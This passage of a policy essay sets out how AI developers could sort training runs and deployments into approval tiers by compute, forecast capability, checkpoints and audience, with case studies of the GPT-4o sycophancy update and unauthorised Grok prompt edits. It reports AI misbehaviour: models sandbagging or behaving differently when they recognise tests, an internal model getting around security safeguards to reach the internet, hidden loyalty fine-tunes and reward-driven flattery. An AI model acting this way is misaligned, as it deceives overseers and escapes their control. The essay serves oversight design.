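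Another problem is that pre-training is no longer the only way to make a model more capable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that returns from larger pre-training runs seemed to be diminishing and that companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation before it answers. Whether pre-training had reached its limits was disputed at the time, but Caputo's concern about thresholds applies either way, because a rule designed around pre-training will miss progress that comes from elsewhere.

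For reinforcement learning, the solution is mostly to count compute carefully. Generating the model's attempts at its tasks can use a lot of compute, even though the attempts don't themselves change the weights. A developer should therefore count every chip assigned to the job, including those that only generate attempts. The Commission's guidelines, published six months after Caputo's paper, include all the compute that updates the weights but exclude the training of the separate models that score the answers.

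Even a careful count of training compute leaves out inference, the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. If a developer lets a finished model run for 100 times as long on each question, the model may solve much harder problems, even though its weights and training total stay the same. The developer therefore needs to treat a large increase in the inference limit as a change to the deployment, with its own approval.

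A compute count can miss most of the compute used to produce a distilled model. Suppose a developer uses a model with a trillion weights, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, to generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains a 10-billion-weight model on that text. Training the smaller model takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating the text takes about 2 × 10²⁴, because each token needs roughly two FLOP per weight. Together, the two steps take about 2% of the compute used to train the large model, and the Commission's rules exclude the large model's training from the smaller model's count.

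Counting the large model's compute toward a distilled model's total would put every distilled model in the top tier, even one that can only sort customers' emails. Leaving it out assumes that the distilled model has learned little of importance from the large one. A sensible compromise is to record the large model as the parent and give the distilled model the same tier until tests show that it is much less capable.

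### Cheap fine-tunes

Compute is least useful for classifying small changes to a powerful model. The fine-tune of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP mentioned earlier would take about half an hour on one eight-chip server and cost less than $10. No practical cut-off would catch it, however much it changed the model's behaviour. The one-third rule would miss it too, because somebody could add more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a 10²⁶ FLOP model before the rule applied.

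An insider may not need a separate job, since small amounts of tampered data can alter a large model's behaviour. If the insider swaps some of the data in an approved run, the FLOP count doesn't change.

Random checks would help only a little. If a developer audited 1% of its small jobs, a particular tampered job would have a 99% chance of going unchecked. The separate approval for use is a better safeguard, as long as it applies to every fine-tuned model, however little compute the fine-tuning used.

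### Compute as a first filter

Despite these weaknesses, compute is useful for setting a run's initial tier, though it shouldn't be the only criterion. A scheduler can apply a compute rule to thousands of jobs a day without human judgment. The rule will reliably flag a new pre-training run on 10,000 chips, which deserves careful review however the team describes it. Reviewers can then use other facts to move a run to a higher or lower tier.

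EU law uses a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk, but allows exceptions in both directions. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model doesn't pose such risk, but must supply the evidence and keep meeting its obligations while the Commission considers the case. The Commission won't exempt a model on the basis of safeguards the developer has added or plans to add, because the model still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce.

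A developer could use similar rules for its own runs. Some features should raise a run's tier automatically, such as a new grading procedure, the removal of safety training, or data meant to change whose instructions the model follows. Biological data could also raise the tier. Belfield suggests that companies disclose how much biological sequence data they train on, because it may give a model dangerous biological abilities.

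Raising a run's tier should be easy, and lowering it should be harder. Any reviewer could move a run up by giving a reason. The team could move it down only with evidence about what the model can do, such as proof that it only forecasts the weather, and agreement from somebody outside the project. A promise to add safeguards later wouldn't be enough.

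## Setting tiers by capability

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A scheme that used California's compute threshold for its top tier would have put those runs in a lower tier. A developer could instead sort runs by what the finished model will be able to do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. But somebody has to approve the run before there is a model to test.

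### Approving a run before there is a model to test

Forecasting partly solves this problem. A developer trains several small models by the same method, measures how performance rises with compute, and extends the curve to the planned run. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's final *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute.

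Neither forecast predicted how dangerous a model would be. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but nobody has a reliable formula for converting loss into the chance that a model can break into a power company's network. Long tasks are especially hard to forecast. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it finishes about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. A forecaster who looked only at finished tasks would see almost no successes from small models and then a sudden jump, so it helps to measure the individual steps as well.

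Forecasts of a model's ability can be wrong, so an approval should cover training only up to a stated level of ability. The change request would give the forecast, its margin of error and the score at which the approval lapses. It would also list the hold points, the planned stages at which the run stops until somebody approves the next part. At each one, testers examine a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights.

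The run can continue while testers examine a copy, so the chips don't have to sit idle. It can then stop at a fixed limit if no approval has arrived. The drawback is that more capable weights will exist before anyone has approved them, so security during the run has to suit the most capable model the run could plausibly produce by that limit.

A raw checkpoint also tends to look weaker than it is. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it has not had the smaller weight updates that developers usually make towards the end of training to improve the model. Testers should therefore briefly train a copy of the checkpoint in both ways before scoring it.

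### A checkpoint that exceeds its forecast

Suppose a developer puts a run in its top tier if the finished model is likely to complete at least 40% of a set of 500 hacking tasks. Three small models, trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, complete 5%, 10% and 19%. The team converts each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), because a straight line through the percentages would eventually pass 100%. The log-odds are −2.94, −2.20 and −1.45, a rise of about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the line to the planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP gives −0.70, or a predicted score of 33%. Since this is below 40%, the reviewers approve the run in the middle tier.

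| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Original forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hold point | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 24% | 25% |
| Second hold point | 5 × 10²⁴ | 28% | 36% |
| End of run | 10²⁵ | 33% | New forecast: 41% |

The score at the second hold point is 36%, below the 40% line. Chance would move a score on 500 tasks by only about four points either way, so something else must explain the eight-point gap. In log-odds, 36% is −0.58. Doubling the compute should add about 0.22 (0.75 × log₁₀ 2), which gives −0.36, or 41%, at the end of the run. Because this projected score is above 40%, the run moves up a tier, although no checkpoint has crossed the line.

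The team now has to put the weights under the top tier's access restrictions, and the top tier's approvers decide whether the run continues. The approvers should ask why the forecast failed. The test tasks may have leaked into the training data, in which case the model is less capable than it looks. Or the team may have used data or methods that weren't in the request. If nobody can explain the result, the approvers have little reason to trust the new forecast either.

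Hold points also give teams a reason to forecast honestly. A low forecast may make approval easier, but it raises the risk of a costly unplanned stop.

One example of a hold point is Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A change request could replace this loose condition with tests to pass.

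Landymore also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. This is a hold point between training and one kind of internal deployment. A fixed wait gives testers time, but it protects people only if it can be extended after a bad result.

### The capability tiers companies use

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has three tiers for each of three risks.

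| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps about as much as public resources, or assists with known methods | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps little more than a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle through connected equipment |
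| Loss of control | Completes multi-step tasks below expert level, and is deceptive only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses leading experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control |

The framework lists harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, as a fourth risk but sets no tiers for it. OpenAI considers monitoring after deployment a better safeguard than testing beforehand. That may be reasonable for misuse by customers, but it is less reassuring for misuse by an insider, who could use an unreleased model to manipulate voters and might be able to switch off the monitoring.

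Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **New weapons.** The model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
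- **Sabotage.** People rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

The sabotage threshold depends partly on how the company uses the model. A model could cross it without further training if given wider access, so the company has to reassess the tier whenever it changes the model's permissions.

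Anthropic currently tests the research threshold only for AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was probably the cause. For example, if compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, progress is ninefold a year. Doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9), which is two years' progress in one.

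At this threshold the policy recommends that even insiders with the greatest access, including the chief executive, should not be able to use the models to cause a catastrophe. It specifically mentions unauthorised changes to models. But Anthropic recommends these safeguards for the whole industry and declines to promise to meet them alone. The policy calls for a strong argument that a model is safe and doesn't prescribe a fixed set of controls, so a developer that borrowed the thresholds would still have to decide which controls each one requires.

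Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. It also has a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give warning before a model reaches them.

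These tiers measure how capable a model is, not whose instructions it follows, so a fine-tune that made a model secretly loyal to one executive would leave its tier unchanged. But the same hidden loyalty is far more dangerous in a model that can run a cyberattack by itself, so a small fine-tune of a highly capable model deserves more checking than the same fine-tune of a weak one.

### What replaced fixed multiples of compute

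Early company policies used effective compute to decide when to test. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. A run with twice the chips and a method twice as efficient would have had four times the effective compute, enough to reach Anthropic's trigger.

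The efficiency part of that calculation was always an estimate, and it works poorly for reinforcement learning. Companies now rely more on regular schedules and judgment. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI runs scalable tests before deployment and adds expert testing when it judges whether a model has reached a threshold.

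The new triggers can catch a dangerous model that used little compute. But they rely on someone to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and that person may not want to delay a launch. The fourfold rule was crude, but an auditor could at least redo the arithmetic. A developer could keep a numerical trigger that automatically requires cheap tests, and use judgment only to add further tests.

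### The EU's lighter route

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, combines the two in this way. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter chooses trigger points for light evaluations, such as automated tests, and justifies its choice. The Code suggests basing them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. Worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment. These trigger points would work well as hold points if the run also couldn't continue until the results were in.

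The Code also has a category for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The main benefit is that the developer can do without the independent outside evaluators it would otherwise need. The comparison is separate for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyberattacks and fail to qualify for biological weapons. It has to meet all these conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise than with the reference model.
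- On relevant, state-of-the-art, lightweight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences in design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think it has increased.

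The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter was published, or have passed the full risk assessment, with a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

Like a standard change, this route relies on an earlier, fuller review. But an IT department approves a standard change in advance, whereas a developer can check a model's benchmark scores only after training it. Each model needs its own comparison, so the route is closer to a low-risk normal change. It can shorten the approval for deployment, but not for the training run.

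Gains that each count as minor could add up. Suppose the reference model answers 30% of a set of biology questions correctly and each update adds two points. If the developer compares each update only with the one before, every gain looks minor, yet after ten updates the score is 50%. The Code's conditions don't clearly prevent this, because a model that used the light route could apparently become the next reference once it had completed the developer's own full assessment. Drift is harder to detect with a small test. With 200 questions, chance alone can move a 30% score by about six points either way, so a two-point gain can't be distinguished from chance.

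A developer can close this gap by comparing every update with the original reference model and limiting the total gain. With a limit of three points, the second update in the example would need a full review. The reference should change only after a review as thorough as the original one.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed *perplexity* as a single measure of progress that companies could share (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower figures are better. To calculate it, a program takes the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. The average is the loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. If a model gave two fragments probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its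 loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, as though it had been guessing among 2.8 equally likely fragments.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91, and observed that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits, which could loosen over time, on how far AI may exceed human ability, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance,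 or any penalty.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but one that doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal reports the figures Kaplan used, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI.

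| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If OpenAI had sorted these models with a line at 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have been in the higher tier and o3 in the lower one, although o3 scored 12 points more. Kaplan presumably picked these models to make the point, so they don't show how often loss ranks models wrongly. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that, at a fixed perplexity, the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true inside a company, models just below a fixed perplexity line would gain about as much in two years as the frontier gains in one. Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models.

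Some objections to perplexity matter less within one company. Different developers measure loss on different text and in different units, but one developer can use the same text every time. It still has to account for changes to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into fragments. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Measuring loss per character would largely solve this problem.

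Teams could still game the tiers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A team inside one company could make the same shift to stay in a lower tier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was, because it would assign zero probability to ordinary text containing that letter. They expect auditors to notice anything so blatant but worry about subtler tricks, such as an odd tokenizer or a different training objective. They still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a wider set of rules.

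Loss is easy to measure throughout a pre-training run, so an approval scheme could automatically raise the run's tier or bring the next hold point forward if loss falls well below the forecast. A loss above the forecast should never lower the tier, because loss suggests a minimum for what a model can do, not a maximum. Pre-training loss is no use for classing later fine-tunes, since it describes the model before them.

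Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with a capability score taken once all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are harder to measure than loss but much closer to what an approver needs to know.

### When the tests are wrong

A model may fail a test because the testers didn't draw out its full ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task on 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will record 20%, but an attacker who can try ten times will succeed at least once about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), if the attempts are independent. Better tools or extra fine-tuning can also raise a score after testing. OpenAI therefore treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. A change request should record how hard the testers tried, including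 the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, so that a reviewer can judge how much to trust a low score.

Some models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than the company believes, and that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI's lowest tier for loss of control already includes models that can subtly underperform when told to.

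An engineer could exploit this by training a model to do badly whenever it recognises the company's tests, which would keep it in a low tier. Testers can make this harder by keeping some tests secret from the project team and by fine-tuning a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the tasks. They should also investigate any checkpoint that scores well below its forecast, since the score may understate what the model can do.

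Even with accurate tests, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November. In the first, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing the next day, Anthropic said it had determined that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. But engineers need to know which tier applies before they start a run.

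The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic revised two of its four thresholds, those for AI research and new weapons, between consecutive risk reports. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. An internal scheme could handle this by recording which version of the threshold applied to each run and stating whether a crossing affects one model, its descendants or every new run.

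Developers need a default for cases where the tier is in doubt. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The same rule would settle the hacking-task example, where the forecast of 41% is too close to the 40% line to call. The rule will sometimes put a harmless run in too high a tier, which takes extra time and money. If it does so for most runs, the developer needs better tests, because accepting weaker evidence to rule out a crossing would only hide the uncertainty.

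## Setting deployment tiers by audience

A capability tier describes what a model can do, but the harm it can cause also depends on who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company let about 50 organisations use the model to secure important software and withheld it from the public, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains.

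A developer can treat each widening of the audience as a separate change with its own request. Seven audiences cover most cases.

| Audience | New risk at this step | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Training team | A few people can copy or alter the weights, often before anybody has tested the model | Yes, except for copies already taken |
| All staff | More people can misuse the model or trust its mistakes, perhaps with fewer filters than customers have | Yes, but the code and decisions it contributed to remain |
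| Autonomous agents inside the company | The model acts without a person checking each step, and may alter company systems or help train its successor | Usually, unless the agents have weakened the controls or made copies |
| Vetted outside testers | Secrets can leak, and somebody may steal a tester's account | Yes, but testers keep what they have learned |
| Restricted customers | Customers may pass the abilities on, and they gain an advantage over everyone left out | Yes, at some cost to customers who rely on it |
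| General public | Rare faults reach millions of people, and some users are malicious | Yes, if the model runs on servers the developer controls |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | People can strip out the safeguards and use the model unmonitored | No |

These steps are not strictly ordered by danger. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. A scheme that only began reviews at public release would have missed that model.

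Agents also make headcounts misleading. One engineer who runs 1,000 copies of a model counts as a single user, so the request should state how many copies will run and what they may do without asking for approval.

Releasing the weights is the only step that can't be rolled back. Developers should assume that someone will train all the refusals out of the model, and should first offer it as a hosted service, which they can withdraw if something goes wrong.

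### Why a small audience can be dangerous

Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass harm. Among 500 million public users, that is 500 people, and if filters stop 99% of them, five succeed. Among 2,000 employees with no filters, the expected number who succeed is 0.002. By headcount alone, the public release is 2,500 times as dangerous.

This reasoning is sound for some risks. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Its main worry about weapons was that large numbers of users would get past the filters, and it thought the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference.

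But the calculation assumes that everyone is equally tempted to misuse a model and can do equal damage. Stix and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this for internal use. An in-house model has looser safeguards and may also have permission to change code and run commands. Access may be limited to one team or a few executives. The company can also apply the model to its most valuable work, especially building the next model. Stix and colleagues argue that if nobody inside the company can check the people who control such a system, a small group or even one person could use it to stage a coup.

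Widening a model's audience increases ordinary misuse but can reduce the danger of a few people gaining power over everyone else. If only five people have a model that finds software flaws, nobody else can match them, and each has more to gain from abusing it than an ordinary user would. When everybody has the model, defenders can use it as well as attackers.

One objection is that no company's lead lasts long enough to exploit. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei describes the leading US companies as rarely more than a few months apart. Short leads offer some protection, but a few months may be enough if the model is also speeding up the company's research.

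Constantin also reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This protects the public from misuse but lengthens the period in which only insiders and selected customers have the strongest models. The company's 14-day wait limits only one internal use, research on later models.

Models may also cause harm without being misused, and here too internal use may be riskier than outside use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered two kinds of misalignment, one already known and one that appears only in certain contexts. It judged catastrophic harm from outside use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

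A developer should consider both how many people can use a model and how few control it. A version with weaker filters that only a handful of executives can use belongs in the top tier. The developer should also need new approval to keep a strong model in-house beyond a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, because the advantage it gives insiders may grow even if nobody makes a new decision.

### Current rules on internal use

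Anthropic's policy requires its regular risk reports to cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models. Any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically counts as one. If Anthropic deploys such a model internally between reports, the next report must explain how the company decided to deploy it and whether that decision still looks reasonable. At least 200 employees receive the full report, which makes it harder for a few people to hide a risky deployment.

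Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, along with monitoring and isolated environments for internal use. The company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders. These searches could catch an engineer who misuses a model, provided the engineer can't edit the logs.

California's rules on internal use cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law's text at Counsel Stack lets developers submit the summaries confidentially and requires incident reports to state whether the incident involved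 internal use.

The state doesn't have to approve anything. If a company opens a model to its staff the day after sending a summary, officials might not learn of the risks for three months.

A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice could make wider user access a trigger for light evaluations, so that it tests a model before opening it to all staff or to agents. But these rules may not cover a model that never leaves the company, because of the AI Act's exemption for research and development.

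Constantin reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. A developer's own scheme should require approval at the same two points.

### Releases limited to vetted users

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview because they maintain software that many others depend on. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

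In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet security requirements and was chosen because a successful attack on its software could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

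The second ground is unusual because it depends on how much harm an organisation's users would suffer without the model. This makes sense for a defensive tool, but it favours large organisations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access, including OpenAI's trusted-access programme, lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools.

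The list of organisations with access therefore needs a separate review. A manager could admit a friend's firm or leave out a critic's without changing any code. Written criteria make such favouritism easier to spot, and publishing the names would help further. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June. There may be a good security reason for that, but then someone outside the sales team should see the full list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those with access.

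By October Anthropic had moved to an application process with three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the grounds for a decision:

- whether the applicant's work is mainly defensive;
- whether Anthropic can confirm who the applicant is;
- whether somebody could divert the model's abilities or legally compel access to them;
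- whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, in which case Anthropic is more cautious;
- which level the applicant wants.

Individuals can apply only for the Defense level. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, while existing members of Project Glasswing move to that level without a new review for current models.

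Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any grant. Customers also need separate approval from Anthropic before using their access to serve their own clients. Even then, those clients may receive only finished work, such as a report, and can't operate the model. Without this rule, one approved security firm could sell the model's abilities to thousands of unvetted buyers, expanding the audience without a new request.

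### How quickly a developer can withdraw a public model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a narrow way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and argued that this didn't justify a recall. By October it was offering newer versions of both models.

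A developer can therefore switch off a hosted model quickly, even one with a large audience. But CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order covered only foreign nationals. Everyone lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign nationals from other users at such short notice. A deployment request should state which groups the developer can cut off separately, how long that would take, and what customers would use instead.

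### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to a public model can change its behaviour for everyone who already uses it, even if it adds no users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, when the company updated the model behind it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

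OpenAI had reviewed the update beforehand. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes four kinds of check: automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

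The fault probably came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main measure and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main measure has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.85 to 0.63. If the two measures have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

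Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good results from the automated tests and the A/B test, and launched the update. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it relied on users' approval and the model had learned in training to please users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In IT terms, both were emergency changes, and they seem to have worked well. Willison (2025) compared the company's later account to a good postmortem of an IT outage.

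Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophantic behaviour clearly contradicted the company's published model specification. OpenAI agreed that the specification discourages sycophancy, but the company had not made this rule into a launch test.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

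The GPT-4o update should have been classed as a major change because it altered what the training rewarded, it reached every user within about a day, and expert testers had unresolved doubts. OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. Senior review of every such update would have added little work, since the company had made only five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

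But senior reviewers would have seen the same encouraging numbers and might have made the same choice. A more useful rule would stop the release until somebody had investigated the testers' doubts and answered them in writing. A slower rollout would have affected fewer people, but it would have revealed the fault sooner only if OpenAI had looked at more than whether users liked the answers.

Reviewers who treat every update as major will soon have no time for the dangerous ones, so OpenAI's conclusion that there is no such thing as a "small" launch goes too far as a rule for sorting changes. An update could stay in a lower class if it does not change the training scores, passes the behaviour tests and raises no objections from testers.

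### The edits to Grok's system prompt

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI edited the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies. The next day, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had violated its policies and values by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI didn't disclose who made the edit.

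xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made the May edit got around it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). A similar failure occurred in February, when an edit made Grok briefly censor some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the February edit on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. Blaming an individual doesn't explain why one person could change the prompt alone, which happened again three months later.

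According to IT-Online, xAI promised after the May edit to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompts can help outsiders notice a slanted instruction, but only if the published text matches the one in use, and it can't reveal a bias trained into the weights. The monitoring team could shorten an incident but not prevent one. The new checks matter most, but because xAI didn't name the person responsible, outsiders can't tell whether the checks would bind someone as senior as that person.

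An instruction about what a public chatbot should say on a political subject should count as a major change, however short it is. It can influence millions of people at once, and an insider may have a personal or political reason to make it. The reviewers should include someone who doesn't report to the person requesting the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the chatbot's prompt could be a standard change, as long as an automatic comparison confirms that nothing else has changed.

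xAI described nothing urgent that would have justified an emergency change, although the hour of the edit might suggest one. Assigning the edit to the right class would not have been enough to stop it, because the person who made it bypassed the review altogether. The class has to be enforced by a technical lock that rejects any edit without a matching approval.

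## Choosing who approves each tier

Before a developer can build such a lock, it has to decide whose approval the lock requires. An IT department can usually rely on the system's owner and a board, but an AI developer has more candidates and more reason to worry about its own senior leaders.

### Eight possible approvers

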